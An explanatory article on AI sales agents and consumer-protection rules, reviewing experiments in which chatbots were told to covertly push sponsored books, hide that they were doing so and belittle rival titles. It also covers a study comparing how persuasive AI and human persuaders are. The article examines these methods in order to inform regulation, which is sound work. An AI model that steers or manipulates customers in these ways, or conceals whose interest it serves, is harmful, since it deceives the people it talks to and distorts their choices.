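# Rules for AI sales agents that persuade customers in conversation

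## AI sales agents and the rules human salespeople work under

An AI sales agent is a system that a seller uses to talk with customers and persuade them to buy. It is built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some agents type in a chat window on a shop's website, and others speak over the phone or through a smart speaker. Customers can ask an agent the same questions they would ask a shop assistant, and it can recommend a product, respond to their doubts and often take the order. Consumer law calls the business behind the sale the trader and holds that business responsible for how the product is sold.

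Selling is a different job from answering questions, even when the same software does both. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of one sales agent on 100 commercial websites. It describes selling as persuasion with a goal. The agent has to find out what the customer needs, recommend something, deal with objections and propose a next step, while the customer may resist. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the agent, so the sales figures call for more caution than the account of how such a system fits together, which is unusually complete.

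Depending on what they sell and where, human salespeople may have to say who they are, stop when the customer says no, recommend only what fits the customer's circumstances, or let the buyer cancel within a set number of days. Legislators wrote most of these rules for human sellers, who get tired, may earn commission and talk to one customer at a time. Which of the rules should bind AI sales agents, and how they would have to change first, is still unsettled.

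### Where traders use them

The simplest AI sales agent is the chat widget, a small window in the corner of a retailer's site. In Tannenbaum's trial, it appeared on every page of the sites of furniture shops, hotels, language schools, freight companies and other businesses. On product pages it greeted the visitor after 25 seconds, at most once per session. PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments, reports in *AI Voice Agents Take Over the Retail Sales Floor* that 43% of retailers in its own research are now piloting autonomous AI shopping agents.

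Amazon's assistant is far bigger and harder to classify. More than 300 million customers used it in 2025 under the name Rufus, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), and in May 2026 the company folded it into a new product, Alexa for Shopping. Much of what it does helps people find things. It compares products, shows a year of price history, and can buy an item automatically once the price falls to a target. But brands also pay for a place in the conversation. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) describes sponsored "prompts", which appear in search results and on product pages and open a chat about the advertiser's product when the shopper clicks. The shopper can then complete the purchase without leaving the chat. Amazon presents the prompts as a "virtual product expert". By its own figures, nearly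 20% of shoppers who interact with a prompt keep talking about that brand, and adding prompts to a brand's advertisement raises conversions by 6%.

When OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, it promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that they would be labeled, kept separate from the answer and have no influence on it. An assistant with a banner underneath is not a sales agent in the sense used here. In September, however, the company announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an advertisement can now start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The conversation is labeled and separate from the chat the user came from, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, and the test covers selected advertisers in the United States. OpenAI still separates advice from advertising,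 but the advertising can now be a whole conversation in which everything the user reads comes from a seller's agent.

Voice agents work in much the same way. Yamada Denki, a Japanese chain of appliance shops, put one on its online store for two weeks in 2026, and about 30,000 people used it. OpenAI's *How avatarin built a 24/7 retail agent with GPT‑Realtime* (2026), which is a customer success story, not a neutral evaluation, gives the example of a shopper who needs a refrigerator for a family of four but has a small kitchen. The agent asks follow-up questions until it can suggest a model. Customers called it "easier to talk to than an actual sales associate" and could speak frankly about their budgets. That frankness helps an honest adviser, but it would equally help a seller who wanted to know how much a customer could be talked into spending.

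In all these cases the customer starts the conversation, or at least walks into the shop. With outbound calls, the seller starts it. *Agent IA outbound* (2026), a sponsored article on the French technology site Clubic, advertises an agent from the telephone-software company Aircall that makes and handles dozens of calls on its own, day and night.

### The parts of a sales agent

In an invented example, an online electronics shop runs a chat agent that sells a $900 laptop and a $150 three-year warranty for it. A student writes that she needs a computer for essays and video calls. She can judge the laptop fairly easily by comparing its price and specifications with those of other machines, but the warranty is much harder to judge. If a typical covered repair costs $400 and nobody needs more than one, the warranty pays for itself on average only when the chance of a repair within three years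 is above 37.5% (150 divided by 400). Almost no customer knows that chance, but the shop may well know it.

The model is the part that writes the replies. A shop can rent a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI, buy one that a vendor has trained further on sales conversations, or combine several. Amazon, for example, has built its assistant from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, its own Nova models and a custom model that draws on its product catalogue and customer reviews. A general model contains a good deal of information about laptops and persuasion, but not about what the shop has in stock today.

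The trader instructs the agent through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the customer types anything. Tannenbaum prints the template from the trial, which instructs the agent to admit that it is an AI if asked, ask about needs before recommending, state only facts that it finds with its tools, and make no offer outside a fixed list. One of the two models in the trial also received advice from a sales trainer, which included answering objections with facts from the catalogue and proposing a concrete next step. At Yamada Denki, the developers wrote the chain's own sales know-how into the prompts and conversation flows, because a good salesperson asks different questions about a refrigerator than about a television.

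All of that is respectable sales practice. But the invented electronics shop could also add "mention the warranty whenever a customer asks about a laptop" to the prompt, or worse, "do not let the customer leave without the warranty". The student would not see either instruction. Editing the prompt takes a minute and changes every later conversation. To get the same from human staff, a manager would have to train them, and some might object or talk to a journalist.

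Catalogue tools are functions that the model can call to search the shop's stock, look up a price or a returns policy, or put an item in the basket. They help keep the model from inventing prices, but they also limit what it can recommend. This makes them a less noticeable way of steering, which means moving a customer's choice towards a product because it serves the seller or a sponsor. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) points out that Walmart decides which products Meta's assistant, Muse, can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks the list. If the shop's search tool puts high-margin machines first, an agent with a neutral prompt can still push the student towards the $900 laptop, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong in the prompt or the transcript.

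An output filter checks each draft reply before the customer sees it. The filter in Tannenbaum's trial compared prices, discounts and policy statements with the site's data to block improvised offers such as "15% off if you order now". Such filters work best on claims that can be checked against a database. They are much less useful when every sentence is true and the problem is what the agent emphasized.

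The last issue is the handover to a person when a customer asks for one or makes a request the agent can't handle. In the trial, a chat with a human associate cost $3.40 and a chat with the agent $0.06, so a trader saves money whenever a customer gives up asking for a person. The trial's auditors therefore counted it as a fault if the agent kept deflecting after a question like "can I talk to someone?"

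Phone agents also need software to manage the timing of the conversation. According to OpenAI, the model on Retell's platform, which supplies agents to call centres, writes the replies and requests the tool calls, while separate software manages when the agent speaks, listens or reacts to an interruption. Whoever adjusts this software also determines how easily a customer can interrupt to say no.

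### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

People expect salespeople to persuade, so rules on selling have to separate acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Persuasion, in the narrow sense, means changing someone's mind with information or reasons they can weigh for themselves. A shop's AI agent does this if it truthfully tells a customer, "You said you cycle with your laptop every day, and this warranty covers drops."

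Deceiving someone means causing them to believe something false, whether with a false statement or a true one chosen to mislead. Saying "Only two left at this price" is deceptive if the warehouse holds forty.

Manipulation is harder to define. Roughly, it means influencing someone's choice by bypassing her judgement, for instance by exploiting guilt, fear or fatigue. A sales agent might say, "Your parents paid for this laptop, didn't they? Imagine telling them you turned down the warranty." Nothing in this is false, but none of it helps the customer judge whether the warranty is worth $150. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden from its target and about when an ordinary appeal to emotion becomes manipulative, so this definition is only reliable in clear cases.

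The difference matters in practice because deception is much easier to check. Tannenbaum's auditors used a list of seven faults. Four are claims or offers that the site's own data can contradict, such as "Only 2 rooms left" when 14 are free, or "Most of our customers choose this one" with no figures behind it. Two are failures to respond to a plain request, either for a human or for an honest answer about whether the agent is a bot. Only the last, pressure after refusal, is about wearing the customer down, and the example given is a third offer after "no thanks, just browsing". The trial also prohibited confirmshaming, which means making a customer feel bad for declining, but the published list has no separate entry for it.

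Much of the steering in AI sales conversations seems hard to check. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instructed chatbots to promote certain books and then classified the chatbots' replies. The chatbots rarely fabricated anything outright. Much more often, they praised the promoted book warmly and described its rivals flatly or with a string of caveats. It is debatable whether this is persuasion or manipulation, since a human bookseller with a favourite does something similar. The chatbot's case is worse because customers take a bookseller's enthusiasm for a personal opinion, whereas a sponsor ordered the chatbot's enthusiasm.

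### How a conversation differs from an advertisement

The shop could also advertise the warranty. It would write the text in advance, a lawyer could read it, and a competitor or regulator who saw the advertisement would see roughly what the student saw. Online advertisers do vary their messages by audience, but they prepare each version in advance. In a chat, the agent writes its sales pitch during the conversation, for one customer, using what she has just revealed about herself.

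The agent can also reply to objections, which often decide a sale and which an advertiser can only guess at. A student who thinks $150 is too much will scroll past an advertisement, but the agent can answer that the cover comes to about $4.17 a month. If she says that she never breaks anything, it can bring up the battery.

An AI agent can also keep talking for as long as the customer does, at a cost of cents, while a human associate has other customers waiting and a shift that ends. This probably makes little difference to most people. In Tannenbaum's trial, the median conversation ran to eight messages with the agent and nine with human staff. But it could make a large difference to the few who find it hard to end a conversation, and the median doesn't show what happens to them.

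Salvi and colleagues point out that a chat has no separate advertisement to skip, because the same model answers the question, selects the products and chooses the words to describe each one. People can skip a sponsored search result, block it, or learn to recognise it, although many are bad at this.

None of this has to work against the customer. If the student mentions that her family's home insurance already covers accidental damage, an agent can advise her not to buy the warranty, which no advertisement for the warranty will do. Whether the agent does so depends a great deal on the trader's instructions and incentives.

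### Three kinds of rule for human sellers

The broadest rules cover all trade with consumers. In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading and aggressive practices, and in the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive ones. Both already apply to AI sales agents, because neither depends on whether the seller is a person or a machine. If a shop's agent invents a shortage of laptops, the shop has misled its customer, just as it would have if an employee had done it. The difficulties are in finding violations and deciding what counts as aggressive when the agent always stays calm.

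Other rules apply to particular sales channels, especially the doorstep and the telephone. They exist because a person who did not go looking for a seller is less prepared, has nothing to compare the offer with, and may find it awkward to end the encounter in her own home. Sellers must therefore say at the outset who is selling and why, and customers can cancel afterwards. This reasoning applies well to an agent that makes outbound calls, but less clearly to a chat widget. The student chose to visit the site, as she would a shop, and can close the tab at any time. However, a greeting that pops up after 25 seconds, from a seller with unlimited time, somewhat resembles a doorstep sale. European law avoids part of the problem by treating online purchases as distance sales with their own cancellation rights.

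The strictest rules cover products, chiefly investments and insurance, whose quality buyers often cannot judge until years later and where a mistake can cost them their savings. Sellers of these products commonly need a licence, and many must find out about the customer's circumstances before they recommend anything. Traders already design their agents around such rules. On the three financial advisory sites in his trial, Tannenbaum limited the agent to explaining services and booking consultations, and did not let it recommend products.

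No rule of this kind covers a laptop. The extended warranty is less straightforward, because some jurisdictions treat it as insurance and others as an ordinary service contract. Depending on where the student lives, the agent may move from a lightly regulated sale to a closely regulated one just by asking whether she would like three years of cover.

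## An experiment on steering book buyers towards sponsored titles

The choice of rules for AI sales agents matters more if the agents can strongly influence what customers choose. Salvi and colleagues measured this influence in January and February 2026 with 2,012 American readers of e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue, using a search page or a chatbot, and some chatbots had instructions to sell particular titles.

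### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and admitted only those who read e-books at least one or two days in a typical week. About three-quarters of the participants used an AI assistant several times a week or more. The catalogue held 5,495 books, priced from $2.99 to $10, from two lists on the book site Goodreads of the best titles of the 2010s and 2020s.

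A participant might ask for novels about the Second World War. In the chat versions, a search tool found the five closest matches and marked one at random as sponsored. The search page showed ten books at a time, two of them sponsored. A participant who ignored sponsorship and was not steered would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The random draw is the main strength of the design because it made the sponsored books, on average, as good as the others and equally well suited to the requests. If far more than 20% of participants chose a sponsored book, the way the system presented the books must have been the cause.

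Salvi and colleagues compared five ways of presenting the books. The search page put sponsored titles at the top. A neutral chatbot also listed sponsored books first, but its system prompt instructed it to ignore sponsorship. A persuasive chatbot was instructed to push participants hard towards sponsored books and never to admit doing so. A labelled version had the same instructions to persuade, but participants were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and the word "Sponsored" appeared beside each promoted book. A concealed version was instructed to persuade without arousing suspicion and to describe all the books at similar length.

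Each participant in the chat versions talked to one of five leading models of the time. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro) and two were Chinese (DeepSeek v3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B).

### What participants chose and what they noticed

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after debriefing |
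|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasive, with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Persuasive and concealed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 26.8% with the neutral chatbot and 61.2% with the persuasive one. The two chatbots used the same models and catalogue and differed only in their system prompts. No single model accounted for the increase. With the persuasive prompt, the share ranged from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the differences between models were not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

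Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot added only 4.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. ProMarket describes an experiment that seems to conflict with this result, in which people who relied on conversational AI for shopping advice tended to spend more without getting better products. The two results may well be compatible, because participants in the book experiment did not spend their own money and chose among similarly priced titles, so an effect on spending would hardly have shown up.

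Salvi and colleagues say that the persuasive chatbot achieved nearly three times the search page's rate. This comparison is a little generous to the chatbot, because a top position on this search page gave sponsored titles almost no advantage. The search page's rate of 22.4% is statistically indistinguishable from 20%. The ratio would be smaller in a shop where a top position sells more. The 34-point gap between the neutral and persuasive chatbots better measures the effect of the instruction to persuade.

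Few participants noticed the bias towards sponsored books. The researchers asked everyone whether they had seen any bias in the recommendations, and asked those who said yes to pick out the favoured books. With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% said yes, and about four-fifths of the books they picked were sponsored. The detection score in the table combines the two answers and counts everyone who said no as zero. With the concealed version, the share of participants reporting bias fell to about the same level as with the search page. Concealment reduced sponsored sales somewhat, but the persuasion rate was still about 14 points above that of the neutral chatbot.

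Customer satisfaction would not have revealed the steering either. Participants rated both the persuasive and the neutral chatbot 4.16 out of 5 on average, and were about equally confident that their book would suit them. A regulator who waits for complaints would probably miss this kind of selling.

### Whether participants wanted the books

To find out how much participants valued their choices, the researchers offered them $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were genuinely convinced, arguing that more would have taken the dollar if the chatbot had talked them into books they did not want.

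That conclusion seems too strong. In every version, more than 60% of participants preferred one dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. Most of them evidently cared little about their book, so the test is weak evidence about conviction. It does make it unlikely that steering made people much less attached to their books. But the catalogue contained only well-rated titles, so readers did not lose much when the chatbot steered them from one novel to another.

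The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasive versions, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points on the search page. Fewer than 40% had kept the book in the first place, so a 5-point fall is a larger share of those who had kept it. With the persuasive chatbot, roughly one in six of them now gave it up (26 of about 152), which is relevant to cancellation rights. Five people switched the other way.

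### Praise for one book, caveats for the rest

To study how the chatbots steered buyers, the researchers listed eleven techniques, six for talking a book up and five for talking one down. Three language models then labeled the techniques used in each book's description in the 1,207 conversations from the persuasive versions. A technique counted only if all three models labeled it. On a sample of 75 descriptions, the resulting labels closely matched those of two human readers.

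The persuasive chatbot used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than when describing their rivals. It appealed to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often, and it made flattering claims that the catalogue did not support, such as that critics consider a book essential, 43 points more often. For provably false claims, such as an inflated rating, the difference was only 3 points.

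Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common in descriptions of unsponsored books than of sponsored ones, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to read the book were 42 points more common. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. In an invented example, the chatbot could, without saying anything false, call one war novel "a story about a family in occupied France" and the sponsored one "a heartbreaking masterpiece, perfect for someone who loves morally complicated characters."

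Playing down the unsponsored books predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than praise did. In the researchers' regression, participants were 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book if the chatbot hedged about all the unsponsored books and none of the sponsored ones than if it hedged about both equally. The corresponding figure was 18.9 points for flat descriptions and 11.8 for appeals to personal taste. General enthusiasm had no measurable association with the choice.

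Praise may still persuade customers. The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, so there were hardly any conversations without praise to compare against. The result for flat descriptions also depends on the least reliable label, because the two human readers agreed less about what counts as flat than about any other technique.

A more basic problem is that these figures don't establish causes. They come from a mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect into the routes through which it works. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, but the model chose its techniques during the conversation, in response to what each participant wrote. Suppose a reader asks for a novel about first contact with aliens, and the only one of the five books that fits is the sponsored one. The model will attach caveats to the other four because they are a poor match, and the reader will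 choose the sponsored book because it is a good one. The caveats then predict the choice without having caused it. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that their coefficients are associations. To test this properly, researchers would forbid some agents to use caveats and check whether they sell less.

The concealed version comes closer to such a test. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the concealed or labelled version, and the share persuaded was 14.8 percentage points lower with the concealed one. Its bias towards flat descriptions of rivals was 8 points, compared with 42 for the ordinary persuasive chatbot, and its bias in appeals to personal taste was 33 points, compared with 65. The prompt changed several habits at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop in persuasion. Still, the result suggests that requiring AI sellers to describe competing products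 at similar length and with similar care might reduce their power to steer customers more than a label would, though the researchers did not set out to test this.

Customers may be able to impose something like this themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a prompt of about thirty tokens, or word fragments, asking for a table defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve language models. A table leaves little room to give one product an enthusiastic paragraph and another a single dull line. The tests examined only the models' replies, so it is still unknown whether people who ask for a table also buy differently.

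### Did the label fail?

Commercial disclosure, the obvious remedy for hidden selling, means telling customers that a product is sponsored or that the agent is trying to sell it. In the experiment, the persuasion rate with a label and warning was 55.5%, 5.7 points lower than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that disclosure modelled on today's online shops is necessary but far from sufficient.

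The lack of a significant difference does not show that the label had no effect. The standard error of the difference is 3.5 points, so a rough 95% interval runs from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1. The data are compatible with a label that did nothing or one that changed the choice of one participant in eight. The published p-value of 0.47 looks more conclusive than it is because it includes a correction for ten comparisons, without which it is 0.10. The researchers had planned their sample to detect differences of about ten points, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

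The results for individual models are another reason to be cautious about concluding that labels have no effect. With four of the five models, the labelled version persuaded fewer people than the unlabelled one, by between 3 and 14 points. With GPT-5.2, it persuaded 12 points more. Only about 80 people used each model in each version, so this pattern may be due to chance.

The researchers also did not randomly assign participants to the unlabelled or labelled version. They tested the unlabelled version between January 19 and 26 and the labelled one between February 9 and 11, and people who sign up in different weeks may differ. OpenAI was introducing advertisements to ChatGPT at about that time, which may have made the later group more alert to paid recommendations. Both groups came from the same website under the same criteria, and any bias is probably small, but the effect in question is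 also small, so the bias could still matter.

It is also unclear how many participants noticed the label. The survey asked about "bias", and someone who saw the word "Sponsored" may have thought of it as ordinary advertising and answered no. Participants who answered no were not asked which books the chatbot had promoted. Salvi and colleagues therefore probably overstate how little people noticed when they write that nearly two in three failed to identify the promoted products despite the labels.

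The label may have reduced the steering by a useful amount, but most of the effect remained, so a label is not enough protection on its own. Even at the favourable end of the interval, almost 49% of participants would have chosen a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% with the neutral chatbot.

### Why a label might do so little

Research on human advisers offers an explanation. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know the adviser has a conflict of interest. Suppose a bookseller thinks a novel deserves six out of ten, but earns a commission on it and calls it a nine. A customer who learns of the commission knows that nine is too high, but not by how much, and may settle on eight.

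The customer's task is even harder when the chatbot undersells rival books. The label on the sponsored book gives her a reason to distrust the praise for it, but no reason to think better of the four other books, which the chatbot has described coldly or with many caveats. Even if she discounts the praise perfectly, she may still believe that the alternatives are dull.

Cain and colleagues also found that disclosure can make the advice worse. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict may feel morally free to exaggerate, or may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, examines both mechanisms further. The book chatbots showed little sign of either. They used almost the same techniques to the same extent with and without the label, except that they sometimes presented the sponsorship as a mark of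 quality. A trader could prohibit that in the system prompt, and a reviewer could spot it in a transcript.

Disclosure might work better in one respect when it comes from a chatbot rather than a person. A patient who learns that her doctor has a financial interest may trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the doctor is corrupt. A chatbot would probably create less of this pressure, since few customers would worry about insulting it.

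Some laboratory studies have found favourable results for disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these results often come from artificial situations, in which the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The label in the book experiment gave a much milder signal. The debriefing was blunter than the label. Participants who had already seen the warning and the labels reacted to the debriefing as strongly as those who had not, so they had evidently not learned from the label what the debriefing told them.

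A second experiment makes it harder to blame the weak result on timing or on indifference to cheap books. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two index funds, one of which would leave the investor with more money whatever the market did. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share who chose the better one by 29.3 percentage points, compared with no advice. The chatbot had about the same influence in another version, where the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's financial interest in the choice.

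Two experiments are limited evidence, and *LLMAdBench* (2026) notes that the effects of disclosure have received comparatively little systematic study. That benchmark places an advertisement at one of four points before, within or after a chatbot's answer, with or without a label, and measures which version people prefer. A label can mark off the advertisement because it is a separate piece of text, whereas the selling in the book experiment ran through the descriptions of all five books. This is one reason Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims altogether.

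### An earlier test with two novels

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) reported a simpler predecessor to the book experiment in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. They had 528 people in the United Kingdom chat for ten minutes with a GPT-4 assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* (a realistic story about love and loss) and *Kafka on the Shore* (a surreal one). They instructed the assistant, through its system prompt, to subtly favour one novel, play down the other and state nothing false.

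When the assistant favoured *Norwegian Wood*, 70% of participants chose that book, compared with 34% when it favoured *Kafka on the Shore*. This gap of 36 points is the distance between two opposite pushes. A neutral assistant would presumably fall somewhere in the middle, which would put the effect of each push at about 18 points. Salvi and colleagues found an effect of 34 points, measured from a neutral chatbot. Their chatbots therefore seem to have steered about twice as strongly, although the models, the number of books and the instructions all differed.

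One transcript shows how the steering worked. A participant said they liked fantasy and crime novels most, which should have favoured *Kafka on the Shore*, but the assistant had orders to sell *Norwegian Wood*. It admitted that *Kafka* was closer to fantasy, then suggested that a realistic novel might be a refreshing change and praised the participant's openness to new genres. When the participant asked about *Kafka*, the assistant gave a fair summary and added that the unresolved ending might frustrate some readers. The participant called this a compelling argument for *Norwegian Wood*. Almost nothing the assistant wrote was untrue, but it used the participant's taste for fantasy as a reason to buy a realistic novel.

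The instructions told participants that the assistant served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others, yet 39% did not notice any attempt to influence them. Participants were still much better at detecting influence than in the later experiment, probably because they knew about the seller, had only two books to compare and could earn a bonus for the right answer.

The swing was about 30 points among participants who noticed the steering and about 45 among those who missed it. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.09), and people who notice steering may be harder to persuade in any case. Still, a 30-point swing among people who noticed fits the later finding that a label leaves most of the steering intact. The choice in the earlier study was hypothetical, whereas participants in the later one believed they would get the book they picked.

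### From cheap books to larger purchases

Salvi and colleagues tested one kind of product in a single session with a median length of about 11 minutes. A participant who chose badly only ended up with a slightly less enjoyable novel. People spending $900 of their own money on a laptop may resist more, or they may rely on the agent more because they understand laptops less well than novels. With repeated use, customers may come to trust an agent or learn to recognize when it is steering them.

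Choosing the sponsored books at random made the effect of sponsorship easier to isolate, but it was unrealistic. A real advertiser would pay to promote a product to the people most likely to want it, which could raise the persuasion rate further but also make the steering less harmful if the match is good. Steering could be more harmful when the sponsored product costs more than an otherwise equal rival. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined conflicts of this kind and found that models can favour the more expensive sponsored product. The book experiment does not measure how many customers would follow such advice, because its sponsored books were no worse than the others.

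The instructions were also unusually forceful. The prompts for the persuasive and concealed versions assured the model that participants had consented to deception, which a trader could not honestly say of real customers. The models seem to have sold hard even without this assurance, since the prompt for the labelled version left it out and 55.5% of participants still chose a sponsored book.

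## Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders

The book experiment compared chatbots with a search page and with each other. It did not include a human bookseller given the same instructions, so it doesn't show whether AI agents sell better than people do. Advocates of stricter rules for AI sellers often assume that they do. If that assumption is wrong, special rules need another justification, such as how cheaply a trader can run thousands of sales conversations at once.

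Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled the studies that directly compared persuasive messages from language models with messages from people. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. But these studies, from 2025 and earlier, mostly tested older models, and in several newer experiments the AI was clearly more persuasive.

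### A quiz with paid persuaders

Human persuaders in laboratory studies often have little reason to try hard, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2026) paid them for results in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. (Philipp Schoenegger was the first author of the 2025 version.) Of 1,242 participants, 354 became persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, earning money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while the others chatted during it with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

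When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. The gap was small when the persuader argued for the right answer (88.6% for Claude and 85.1% for humans) and larger when the persuader argued for a wrong one (45.7% and 35.4%).

These compliance rates include people who would have picked the same answer anyway, so accuracy is a better measure. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Misleading advice lowered that by 15.1 points when it came from Claude and by 7.8 points when it came from a paid human. Truthful advice raised it by 12.2 points when it came from Claude and by 7.8 when it came from a human. Claude's effect was about twice as large as the humans' for misleading advice and about one and a half times as large for truthful advice. Its advantage was smaller for truthful advice partly because a truthful persuader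 could only correct the roughly 30% of answers that would otherwise have been wrong.

The advantage also depended on the model. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the AI beat the humans only when it argued for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%), and its overall lead of 3.2 points could be due to chance. This comparison is weaker than the first because the researchers reused the human persuaders from the original study.

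Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, while the humans' performance held steady. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, and afterward they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Resisting a human persuader in the same way made no difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount an unreliable AI. Claude's repetitive phrasing may also have put them off.

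This kind of protection works only for people who know some of the answers. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will notice when a persuader argues for Sydney. The student in the invented electronics shop doesn't know how often laptops break, and she may talk to the shop's agent only once.

### Debaters and professional fundraisers

The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary survey participants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared much stronger human persuaders with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In their first three experiments, people in the UK rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine.

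Some of the human persuaders were the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. A third group consisted of professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The best in each group could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

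| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more claims, but their one-point improvement was not statistically significant.

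The fourth experiment comes closest to selling. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from Appco, which had raised money for that charity for seven years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These results probably overstate the AI's lead over a shop's own chat staff. The platform blocked copying and pasting, whereas a shop can give its staff prepared answers to paste. Persuaders also could not type while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that they did not test experienced salespeople, who may do better. Tannenbaum's trial, by contrast, compared an AI agent with human shop staff, with real customers.

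Most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. This fading matters less to a seller, who needs the customer to be convinced only until she pays, than to the customer, who still has the warranty after her enthusiasm has gone.

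### Speed, volume and other explanations

The elite debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, the researchers made some of the models write messages of about 50 words and wait about 92 seconds before each reply. The estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

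The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they changed opinions. If the same holds in a shop, an AI sales agent could give a customer who doubts the warranty a dozen facts about screens, batteries and repair times before she states her first objection.

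It is less certain that the claims themselves persuade people. The restriction changed the length and speed of the messages together, and long, instant replies may persuade partly because they leave people little time to think of counterarguments. People may also mistake a large number of arguments for a strong case.

Liu and colleagues instead pointed to words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". In their quiz, Claude used more of these words than the humans did, and conversations with more of them produced more compliance. This explanation doesn't seem to hold generally, because in the experiments with debaters the AI used fewer such words than the humans and still won.

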